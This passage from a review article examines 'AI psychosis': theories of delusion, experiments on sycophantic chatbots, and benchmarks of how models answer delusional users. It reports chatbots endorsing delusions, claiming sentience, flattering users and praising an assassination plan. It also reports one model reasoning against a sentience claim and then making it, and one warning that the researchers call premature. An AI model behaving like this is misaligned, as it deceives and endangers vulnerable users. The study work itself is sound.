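This account predicts that exposure and vulnerability will multiply each other's effects. An extra hour of chatbot use at night should raise the risk more for people who already sleep badly, have a history of trauma or have mild psychosis-like traits than for people with none of these vulnerabilities. Ms A's relapse, which followed poor sleep and involved little encouragement from ChatGPT, fits this prediction. The case of the Danish student, who was under strain but slept normally on most nights, fits less well.

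Finding that heavy users have more symptoms would not confirm the account because, as Olisaeloka and colleagues point out, vulnerability may also lead to heavy use. Researchers would need to measure vulnerability, sleep and chatbot use before any symptoms appeared and then follow people over time. Hudon and Stip call for studies of this kind and make no causal claims. There is little evidence so far. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, and six of them were conceptual.

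### Why some beliefs survive the evidence

The two-factor theory of delusion separates how a strange idea arises from why the person keeps it. Max Coltheart, Robyn Langdon and other psychologists developed the theory largely from studies of people with brain injuries. In Capgras delusion, for example, a man may believe that an impostor has replaced his wife. The first factor is an abnormal experience. He recognises her face but no longer has the usual emotional response to it, so she seems like a stranger. Some people with brain damage lose that response without becoming deluded, so the theory adds a second factor, an impaired ability to reject an implausible belief.

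A chatbot could plausibly supply something like the first factor. The Danish student felt that ChatGPT knew him after it analysed his diary, and Brooks saw programs apparently confirm his theory. The second factor is harder to attribute to a chatbot, because the theory treats it as an impairment in the person. Brooks kept testing his belief against a bad source, and he dropped it within an hour of getting a good answer elsewhere. Someone with the second factor would have kept the belief after that answer, so Brooks's ability to weigh evidence seems to have been working.

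*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) distinguishes the content of a delusion from its form, and argues that AI provides new content but not a new form. The chatbot may therefore explain why a patient's delusion is about a sentient machine without explaining why the patient is deluded.

The same distinction limits what the rational-user models can explain. A user who follows Bayes' rule always responds to good evidence, so even at 99% confidence they don't have a delusion in the clinical sense. Chandra and colleagues use the word "delusional", but their model describes how a reasonable person becomes very confident in a false belief.

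### Whether the belief belongs to the pair

Osler proposes that a false belief can extend beyond the user's head. She draws on distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can include tools and other people as well as the brain. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers give the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook is part of his memory because it does the job that memory does for other people.

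In Osler's version, Otto relies on a chatbot instead of a notebook, and it adds an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art" to his list of favourite places. He then searches Manhattan for a museum he seems to remember. On her view, the chatbot and its error have become part of his remembering. She treats this as a matter of degree, with a tighter link between person and tool when the tool is always available, it adapts to the person and the person trusts it.

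Osler's main real-life example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had a loaded crossbow and said he had come to kill the Queen. In the preceding weeks he had told "Sarai", his companion on the chatbot app Replika, that he was an assassin. The chatbot replied that it was impressed and called his plan "very wise". Clinicians later judged that he had psychosis. Osler argues that Sarai helped him develop the plan, as a journal might have, and also appeared to be another person who believed in it.

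Separating the content of a belief from the conviction behind it helps to test the claim. The content can be spread across a user and a chatbot, as when Brooks relied on programs he didn't understand. But the conviction was his, and he stopped believing the theory even though everything ChatGPT had written in its favour was still in the transcript.

A defender of the distributed view could reply that Brooks ended the joint system when he stopped trusting ChatGPT, just as Otto would lose part of his memory if he stopped trusting his notebook. That may be right, but the system then depends on trust, which is a state of the user. Otto also consults his notebook without questioning it, whereas Brooks repeatedly asked whether ChatGPT was right. Osler does not attribute human mental abilities to the chatbot, and she thinks much of her argument holds even if readers reject distributed cognition.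 The part that still holds is a claim about how the belief develops, and it doesn't require anyone but the user to believe anything.

Osler also speculates that chatbots make people more likely to act on delusions. Psychiatrists have long observed that many patients don't. Eugen Bleuler, who coined the word "schizophrenia", remarked that none of his patients who thought they were generals had ever tried to act like one. A chatbot's confirmation might make a private belief feel shared, and so worth acting on. Chail, Brooks and the Danish student all acted on their beliefs, but people who act are also the ones whom courts, journalists and hospitals notice.

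### Where the accounts disagree, and what they leave out

The accounts imply different outcomes if a chatbot stops flattering its user or if the user stops using it:

| Account | The chatbot becomes impartial, but conversations stay as long | The user stops using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Rational user (Chandra and colleagues) | The belief weakens as impartial facts arrive | The belief stays as strong until other evidence arrives |
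| Feedback threshold (Ghosh and colleagues) | The belief drifts back towards the user's own leaning | The same |
| Stress and vulnerability (Hudon and Stip) | Limited improvement while the user still loses sleep and avoids people | Improvement as sleep and company return |
| Two-factor theory | A mistake fades, but a delusion may not | A delusion may continue without the chatbot |
| Distributed delusion (Osler) | The user loses a partner who confirms the belief | The user also loses access to much of the detail |

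More than one account could be right, even about the same person. A user might become confident by misreading flattery, then lose sleep over the supposed discovery and become ill.

Chandra and colleagues' model leaves out friends and other outside evidence, and this omission greatly affects its predictions. Suppose a naive user has reached 99.2% confidence and then consults the mathematician from the first example, who rejects the theory. She rejects 20% of true theories and 90% of false ones, so her rejection should divide the odds that the theory is true by 4.5. That cancels nearly four of the 12 confirmations, and the user's confidence falls only to 97%. Four equally reliable, independent experts would have to reject the theory to bring the user's confidence below 50%. A real user might ask the chatbot about the experts' objections and come away reassured, as Brooks did when his brother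 said he seemed manic. Ghosh and colleagues do include outside evidence, but they leave the influence of teachers and other users to future work.

A single yes-or-no fact also can't represent a belief that keeps changing. Brooks's belief began as a loose idea about numbers, then grew to include broken encryption and later a message from aliens. Each addition made the whole story less likely, because more things had to be true at once, but may also have made it feel more coherent.

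Finally, the model assumes that the chatbot has access to facts about the disputed question. Osler gives the example of a user who asks how to recover an inheritance that their mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. The chatbot can look up Swiss law, but its only information about the mother comes from the user, so even an impartial chatbot would have no independent evidence to report. The same is true when a user asks what a partner is thinking, as many did in the Claude conversations.

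## Experiments with human users

Researchers cannot ethically try to make people deluded, so they measure milder outcomes: how sure people become of an idea, whether they will reconsider it, how much they rely on a chatbot and how they get on with other people. People who seek out a flattering chatbot may differ from those who don't, but an experiment can assign the chatbot at random, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the chatbot.

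### Guessing a rule with a chatbot's help

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction that people can grow surer of an idea without getting closer to the truth. In their version of a 1960 puzzle, a participant saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated the guess from 0 (certainly wrong) to 100 (certainly right). A chatbot then gave three more numbers that fit the true rule, and the participant guessed again, for three rounds in all. The true rule was that all three numbers were even, but a natural first guess is "numbers that go up by two", which a set such as 8-10-12 seems to confirm.

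The 557 online participants all used GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, but the researchers gave it different instructions for different groups:

| How the chatbot chose its numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions about choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
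| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

In a fifth group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% found the rule.

The chatbot with no special instructions did about as badly as the one told to confirm people's guesses. True examples that happened to suit the guess were enough, as in Chandra and colleagues' model of ideal reasoners. But the ordinary chatbot raised confidence by only about five points out of 100. Most of the gap in confidence between the groups arose because people shown random numbers became much less sure. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an ordinary chatbot keeps people from useful doubt than that it makes them strongly convinced.

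In one planned comparison, people who saw contradicting numbers found the rule more often than people who saw confirming ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). Random numbers may have worked better than contradicting ones because they contradict several wrong rules at once. The set 2-8-14 contradicts "goes up by two" but still fits "goes up", whereas random even numbers need not go up.

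In the group that saw random numbers, 16.1% of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the group that saw confirming numbers. This difference in dropout can't explain the result, because even if all the missing people had stayed as confident as they began, the average fall would still have been about 48 points. A bigger limitation is that the median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a puzzle with nothing at stake.

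### Being told you are in the right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied quarrels. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

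The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. Participants in all three experiments then rated, on seven-point scales, how much they believed they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise mend things.

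| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, human-like or machine-like tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These numbers are the differences in average rating between people who got an endorsing reply and people who got a disapproving one. The effect also appeared in the messages participants wrote to the other person. Among those who got a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got an endorsing one.

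Labelling the reply as AI made people trust it less but didn't make it less persuasive. A warm, human-like tone made no significant difference to their judgments. Participants rated endorsing replies as better, trusted their source more and were about 13% more willing to return to it. Some called the endorsing chatbot "objective", and people who saw their adviser as more objective were more swayed by it.

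None of the three experiments had a neutral chatbot, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as mild approval. A one-point difference could therefore mean that endorsement made people surer, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026, a team that includes Cheng and Lee) did use a neutral chatbot, in an experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person any more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. This suggests that disapproval accounts for some of the earlier difference, although blame and perspective-taking aren't quite the same as feeling in the right.

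Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to become more confident. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked for ambiguous cases, in which opinions could still shift, and for relatively low-stakes ones, to limit distress. Minor, ambiguous quarrels are very different from a belief that someone has defended for weeks.

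### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the experiment with 1,099 people in addition to their five main studies, which had 3,075 participants. Three of the five involved at most a single conversation. The effect sizes here are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large. People said they wanted emotional support and validation more from friends and family than from AI (*d* = 0.77 and 0.64), but a sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than a neutral one did (0.54 and 0.73). After talking to the sycophantic one, people expected that a friend or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18), and they felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26). Someone who feels this way about a false belief might never raise it with a person who could object.

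In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The sample was representative of the country in age, gender and ethnicity. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic group with the neutral one.

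| Outcome | Result in the sycophantic group | Size (*d*) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for people over AI as a source of advice | Weaker | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | Lower | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Time spent with other people | No clear difference | 0.03 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No clear difference | 0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility | No clear difference | 0.01 | 0.861 |
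| Rating oneself above the average person | No clear difference | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | No clear difference | 0.11 | 0.080 |

The sycophantic group's drop in satisfaction with other people's company was small, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, and the researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main one. The group did not spend less time with other people.

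The result closest to a test of a delusional spiral was also null. Participants rated their certainty in their own view after every conversation. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were surer than those with the challenging one but no surer than those with the neutral one, and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. The only rating that rose was how well people felt the chatbot understood them. But a false belief had little chance to build up, because the software erased the chat history after each conversation and participants could choose a new topic every time. Users who become trapped in a theory usually return to the same one, and they or the product carry over conclusions from earlier conversations.

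In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, unlabelled, for three turns each. Of these, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who preferred another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A user who can choose an assistant's manner may well choose the one least likely to correct them.

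### Replika and word games

Two other trials studied chatbot companionship more generally, rather than flattery alone. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, the companion app that Chail used, or playing word games such as Wordle. The 155 who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week.

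Replika had no significant effect on loneliness, social health (satisfaction with one's relationships and social life) or people's own reports of how the task had affected their relationships. The Replika group wanted company and support more than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Replika also did not seem especially habit-forming. Four weeks later, 22% of those who answered a follow-up survey had continued using it, compared with 62% for the word games.

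The trial had 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, so it could easily have missed a small effect. If Replika had lowered social health by 0.20 standard deviations, the size of the drop in satisfaction in the sycophancy study, the trial would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked people how human the chatbot seemed, including whether it was conscious of itself. This is the only measure in these trials that comes close to a common delusion, as belief in a conscious AI was the leading theme in the support group's reports. People who wanted company more at the start saw Replika as more human (a correlation of 0.40, where 0 is no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but lonelier people did not. Those who saw it as more human also reported that it affected their relationships more (0.52), mostly for the better.

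Participants weren't randomly assigned to see Replika as more or less human, so these correlations may not reflect cause and effect. Participants who attributed more human qualities to the word games also reported larger effects on their relationships (0.33), so part of the link may come from how people answer questionnaires. The researchers used the scores to predict social effects, so we can't tell from the trial whether three weeks of chatting made anyone more likely to think that Replika was conscious.

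### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ChatGPT use over several weeks, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers assigned 981 people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use.

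People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes in every condition. Using it more may have harmed them, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more because they are lonely. The trial couldn't separate these explanations, because the researchers set only a minimum amount of use and let participants decide the rest. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the null result means only that outcomes were similar across the voices and topics, and ChatGPT itself could still have had an effect. All the groups used ChatGPT with its usual level of agreement, so the trial offers no evidence about sycophancy.

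Averages can also hide harm to a few people. In the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) examined more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional ones.

### How far this applies to entrenched false beliefs

The trials lasted at least as long as some of the known cases. Brooks developed and abandoned his theory within three weeks, and the Danish student's episode took about four. But trial participants talked much less. The Replika trial required three and a half hours of conversation in total, and the ChatGPT trial less than two and a half, whereas Brooks averaged more than ten hours a day. The ChatGPT participants exchanged roughly 300 messages each, while the 19 users studied by Moore and colleagues averaged more than 20,000,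 or about 12,000 without the two heaviest users. Trial participants also started with an unfamiliar set-up, while people in the accounts collected by Morrin and colleagues had typically used chatbots for a year.

The participants differed too. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable Replika users with 47 less vulnerable ones and found no difference in how much the chatbot affected their social lives. But they defined vulnerability by factors such as loneliness, low self-esteem and the number of mental health conditions, and none of the trials specifically recruited people prone to psychosis. Even if researchers had checked all 981 ChatGPT participants with a perfect test and found no new delusions, the true rate could still have been as high as about one in 330.

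These experiments came closer to testing ordinary errors. The number puzzle shows that a person can keep a wrong idea because a chatbot gives only examples that fit it, and the experiments on quarrels show that people judge real events differently depending on whether a chatbot approves or disapproves. An amateur with a worthless theory could plausibly go wrong in the same way, at least to begin with. No experiment has shown that repeated sessions make such an error harder to give up. The three-week study of sycophancy was long enough to test this, but it measured how certain people were about a series of personal decisions, and neither companionship trial tracked a disputed belief.

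### A study that could close the gap

Researchers could recruit people who are already developing an idea with an assistant, such as a scientific theory or an invention, and follow them for several months. Independent experts would assess each idea at the start. Half the participants, chosen at random, would keep their usual assistant and the rest would get a less sycophantic version, so the study would leave nobody worse off. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares a control with both a baseline chatbot and a more sycophantic one. Assigning people a more sycophantic chatbot may be acceptable for a few minutes, but it would be hard to defend over months. Researchers could also turn persistent memory on or off at random to test whether carrying a belief between sessions makes it stronger.

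The researchers would record participants' sleep, mood, psychiatric history and previous chatbot use before the study began, then ask them about the same idea each week. Confidence alone wouldn't be enough to identify a serious delusion, so they would also measure preoccupation and distress, which *The Dynamics of Delusion* counts among the signs of a clinically serious delusion. At the end, participants would hear the experts' verdict and the reasons for it. Those who then dropped a bad idea had made an ordinary mistake, while those whose conviction didn't change would need a clinical interview.

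Researchers would also need to confirm that the two assistants differed in use. In tests of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire for users, people rated deliberately flattering chatbots far higher on sycophancy than restrained ones (*d* = 2.32). The difference was much larger for uncritical agreement (2.17) than for excitement (0.46), so people weren't reacting only to a cheerful tone.

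A trial would need about 1,600 people per group to reliably detect a difference in confidence of 0.1 standard deviations. If one user in 1,000 became deluded with the usual assistant and the better version halved that risk, detecting the difference would take about 47,000 people per group. A trial can therefore realistically test whether users become more confident in ordinary false beliefs, but measuring the risk of delusion would require a much larger observational study.

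Even the smaller trial would need safeguards:

- Clinicians would screen out people with current psychosis or mania, and anyone with a history of either would take part only under the care of their own doctor.
- Participants would know from the start that their assistant might wrongly agree with them, and would name a friend or relative for the team to contact.
- Clinicians independent of the company would review sleep, distress and any plans to act on the belief, with the power to take a person out of the study and arrange care.
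- Anyone about to spend their savings or leave a job over the idea would hear the experts' verdict at once.
- The team would follow everyone up for months afterwards and keep the chat logs under strict access rules.

These protections would weaken the test. Screening removes some of the people most at risk, and asking participants each week how sure they are of a belief may prompt them to check it. Clinicians would also have to step in as soon as someone began to lose sleep over a secret mission, so the trial could show how a belief starts to harden but not what happens if nobody intervenes.

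## Tests of chatbots with long conversation histories

Researchers can test a chatbot on a long delusional conversation without involving a vulnerable person, which avoids the ethical limits on experiments with people. Such tests cover only the assistant's contribution to a jointly built belief. They measure how often the assistant endorses the belief, adds to it, questions it or suggests outside help.

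Researchers have used three main designs:

| Design | How it works | What stays the same for every chatbot | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Researchers write the user's messages in advance, and the chatbot answers them in order | The user's messages | The user can't react to the replies |
| Simulated user | Another language model plays the user | The opening message and the user's character | Each chatbot has a different conversation, with a user who may not behave like a person |
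| Replay | The chatbot receives an existing conversation as its own history and writes the next reply | Everything before that reply | The chatbot might never have taken the conversation there itself |

Only a simulated user can build on the chatbot's replies as a real user does. A script sends the same fourth message whether the chatbot agreed with the third or objected to it. The AI researcher Sam Paech released Spiral-Bench, which uses a simulated user, in 2025. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes 30 conversations of 20 turns, in which the language model Kimi K2 plays a trusting, easily influenced "seeker". *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, also used a language model to write the later user messages in some of its conversations. Chatbots that broke one of the benchmark's rules in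 their first reply tended to break it again later. *EUDAIMONIA* presents this result only as a check on its first-reply scores, because the later user messages were all simulated.

### Scripts of 12 and 30 messages

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, an early scripted test. It has 16 conversations of 12 user messages each, in which a lonely or curious user develops a delusion and then plans to act on it. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half the scripts and only hints at them in the rest. An LLM judge scored replies from 0 (challenges the delusion) to 2 (endorses or elaborates on it). Eight models averaged 0.91 and suggested professional or social help in 37% of the turns that the judge checked for it. They did worse when the user only hinted, averaging 1.07 compared with 0.76 for the open scripts, and suggested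 help about half as often.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on psychosis-bench, at 0.26, but was among the worst of 15 models in a longer test from *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026). The test's script has 30 messages, one per day, from a man who is stressed, isolated and sleeping badly. He begins by asking whether companies track his data. By day 18 he wonders whether other people's doubts are evidence that algorithms have manipulated them. On day 21 he starts asking whether the AI is different from other algorithms, and by day 30 he is convinced that the AI is his ally.

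Four psychology students rated how each reply treated the man's state of mind. The lowest rating was for replies that treated his message purely as a question about technology, and the two highest were for replies that identified a possible mental health problem. The researchers also recorded which replies advised him to talk less, or not at all, to the model or to chatbots in general.

| Models | First saw a possible mental health problem | Days with advice to step back from the chatbot |
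|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | Days 3 to 6 | 23 to 28 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | Days 7 and 14 | None |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1; GPT-4o; Gemini 3.1 Pro | Days 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | None |

The two tests probably disagree about Claude Sonnet 4 because they measure different things. Many of the users in psychosis-bench state a delusion or a dangerous plan, which a model can reject directly. The man in the 30-day script mostly asks questions, and a model can answer each one factually without detecting that he is becoming ill. Each model also completed the 30-day script only once, so some of the dates might change in a second run.

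Six models changed their approach between days 21 and 26, just after the man began to include the AI in his delusion. His questions about the AI may have prompted the change, since he had already been explaining away disagreement for several days. But the test had no version of the script without those questions, and the messages were also becoming more alarming in other ways.

The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem, but they reassured the man and offered their own help without ever suggesting that he step away from them. Sterna and colleagues argue that this could undermine the warning, since he already sees the chatbot as his one reliable ally. But advice to step back is only an indirect sign that a model has recognised its own part in a delusion. A model could firmly deny being the man's secret ally without telling him to take a break, and the researchers didn't rate such denials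 separately.

Early warnings can also be mistaken. When Claude Haiku 4.5 first advised the man to stop, on day 3, he had said only that he had slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, and had asked whether companies could subtly influence people's habits. Many people have such worries without becoming psychotic. Sterna and colleagues call the advice premature. They didn't run a second script about someone who stays well, so the study can't show how often a cautious model would give unnecessary warnings.

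### One history at three depths

In both scripted tests, the models wrote their own side of the conversation, so a model that agreed early had a different history from one that objected. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) removed that difference in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*. A researcher played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot was calling itself "Anima", claiming to be developing consciousness and helping Lee log evidence for the simulation.

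The researchers tested five models with none of this history, the first 50 turns or all 116. They sent each model the same set of worrying messages, such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk and for safety. Risk covered endorsing the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI. Safety covered questioning the delusion, showing concern, calming Lee and referring him to other people.

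| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of more history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change, with high risk from the start |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12, and safety fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then was 2.47 at 116 |
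| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns and stayed about there |

The same history made some models worse and others better. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphor or philosophy. After 50 turns, the conversation contained evidence that he meant them literally, and GPT-5.2 refused to help him design experiments to test the simulation.

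Gemini 3 Pro often tried to prevent harm through premise acceptance, meaning that it worked from within the user's false assumption without questioning it. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, saying they would protect his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. The advice is good, but the reason given for it confirms the delusion, and Lee could reject the advice by deciding that the simulation works differently. Claude Opus 4.5 occasionally did the same when given the full conversation history. In one reply, it discouraged Lee from recruiting followers while assuring him that "the ledger is real".

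Praise was uncommon in these replies and wasn't correlated with risk. Some of the most harmful replies contained no flattery but took the simulation for granted. This fits the statistical model of the 19 users' logs, in which whether a chatbot kept up its delusional talk depended more on its own earlier messages than on the user's. A developer who trained a chatbot only to stop complimenting people could miss this problem.

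Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 often apologised to Lee for having encouraged him, although the early version of GPT-5 had written those replies and the software presented them to each model as its own. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that an apology may help a user to accept a sudden change of position, which is plausible but untested. An apology isn't evidence that a model can identify what it did, and neither were ChatGPT's confessions to Brooks and Torres. When told in one test message that the conversation was an experiment and asked for an assessment, Gemini 3 Pro accurately described how it had reinforced the delusion, whereas GPT-4o defended its conduct. Gemini could therefore identify the problem when asked, but it hadn't used that ability to help Lee.

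The study used one invented story and, with few exceptions, one reply per model for each message and depth. Later turns were also more extreme than earlier ones, so the effects of length and content can't be separated.

### Replaying real conversations

In *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Moore, Mock and colleagues used real conversations instead of an invented story. The conversations came from 18 of the 19 users whose logs researchers had already analysed. They cut the logs into overlapping windows of up to 20 messages. For each of 16 chatbot behaviours, they chose up to 50 windows that clearly showed it. This gave 589 different histories, some of which they used for more than one behaviour.

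The test covers every user message in a window of the conversation. For each one, the model reads the original conversation up to and including that message and writes a reply. An LLM judge (GPT-5.1) scores the reply for the behaviour in question, and the software then discards it. At the next message, the model reads the original chatbot's reply instead of its own, so its earlier replies, good or bad, don't make the later ones easier or harder.

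The 16 behaviours fall into five groups: sycophancy, delusional behaviour, expressions of attachment, facilitating harm and discouraging harm. Delusional behaviour includes endorsing a delusion, claiming sentience, overstating the chatbot's abilities and using mystical themes. The table covers four of the behaviours and gives the percentage of replies that showed each one, for the original logs and for one or two models from each developer.

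| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Claims or implies sentience | Gives the user's ideas grand significance | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 85.4% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 6.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 22.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 33.3% | 37.4% |
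| Qwen3.5-397B (low reasoning) | 19.4% | 26.7% | 24.5% | 14.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 37.4% |

Each column uses different windows. The self-harm column covers only conversations in which the user had expressed suicidal thoughts.

The rates for the original logs are high because the researchers looked for windows where a behaviour was unusually frequent, then kept those where it was clearest. The judge had labelled 28.6% of the chatbots' messages across the users' full logs as endorsing a delusion, compared with 85.4% in the chosen windows. Any new set of replies would probably score lower, even from the same model, because this selection favoured stretches where the behaviour was frequent partly by chance.

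The overall rate of delusional behaviour was 86.2% in the original logs, 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. About half of the apparent improvement from the logs to GPT-5.4 therefore appears without a newer model. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the GPT-4o rerun is fairer and still shows a large fall. Mystical themes appeared in 41.1% of GPT-5.4's replies in the windows chosen for them, and account for about two-thirds of its remaining delusional behaviour.

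Selection may not explain the whole gap between the original logs and the rerun. The researchers used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024 for the rerun, and some users may have talked to a later, more flattering one. The original chatbots may also have had persistent memory, instructions from the company and much longer conversations to draw on. Moore and colleagues therefore think their test may underestimate how often such behaviour occurs in some real products.

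Newer models weren't consistently better. Delusional behaviour rose from 32.3% in GPT-4 Turbo to 50.3% in GPT-4o before falling in GPT-5.4. Larger models weren't consistently better either. GPT-5.4 Mini had a lower rate (11.2%) than both the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano (18.0%) and the full GPT-5.4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate (64.1%) than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). Expressions of attachment were about twice as common in Claude Opus 4.7 (27.0%) as in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (13.6%).

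Some models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, but more of this reasoning made little difference. It lowered GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by 2.6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The larger Qwen model often used its reasoning to justify a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction or role-play. In one case, it wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, then told the user about the mission it had been "born for".

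A model with a low rate of harmful behaviour could still fail to protect the user. The small Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional behaviour, at about 13%, but it discouraged suicide or violence in only 5.0% of replies where the user had expressed such thoughts. The original chatbots did so in 25.0% and GPT-5.4 in 63.2%.

These rates are based on labels from GPT-5.1, which matched the majority label about 80% of the time on messages that people had also labelled. Each user contributed between three and 99 windows, but leaving out any one user didn't reverse the main comparisons between models. To protect privacy, the researchers replaced real names with invented ones, sometimes full names with professional titles. These may have looked odd enough for a model to detect that it was being tested.

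### Whether more context makes replies worse

The windows are short compared with conversations that ran to thousands of messages, so Moore and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 up to 400 of the messages before each window. With 350 extra messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional behaviour also became more common, and the model discouraged violence less often.

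The 30.0% self-harm figure covers all the chosen windows, but the 41.1% figure can include only those with at least 350 earlier messages. Users who talk for that long may write about suicide in ways that are harder to recognise, which could account for some of the rise.

A longer history also contains more bad replies for the model to imitate, so the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points and the rate of expressions of attachment by about six. The added messages also lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about four points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

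This seems to conflict with the study of Lee's conversation, in which GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, became safer with more history. One likely reason is that the two studies started with different amounts of history. With no history, GPT-5.2 had only a single message to judge whether Lee was ill from, and 50 turns gave it much more evidence. GPT-5.4 usually had several delusional messages from the window already, so hundreds more would add less new evidence about the user but still give the model more of the story to continue.

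If that is right, context could help a model at first and harm it later. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score was higher at 50 turns than at 116, which fits this pattern, but the drop is too small to establish it. A better test would give several models the same real conversation at many lengths, from one message to several thousand. The extended test covered only GPT-5.4, and other models may respond to long histories differently.

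### The app and the programming interface

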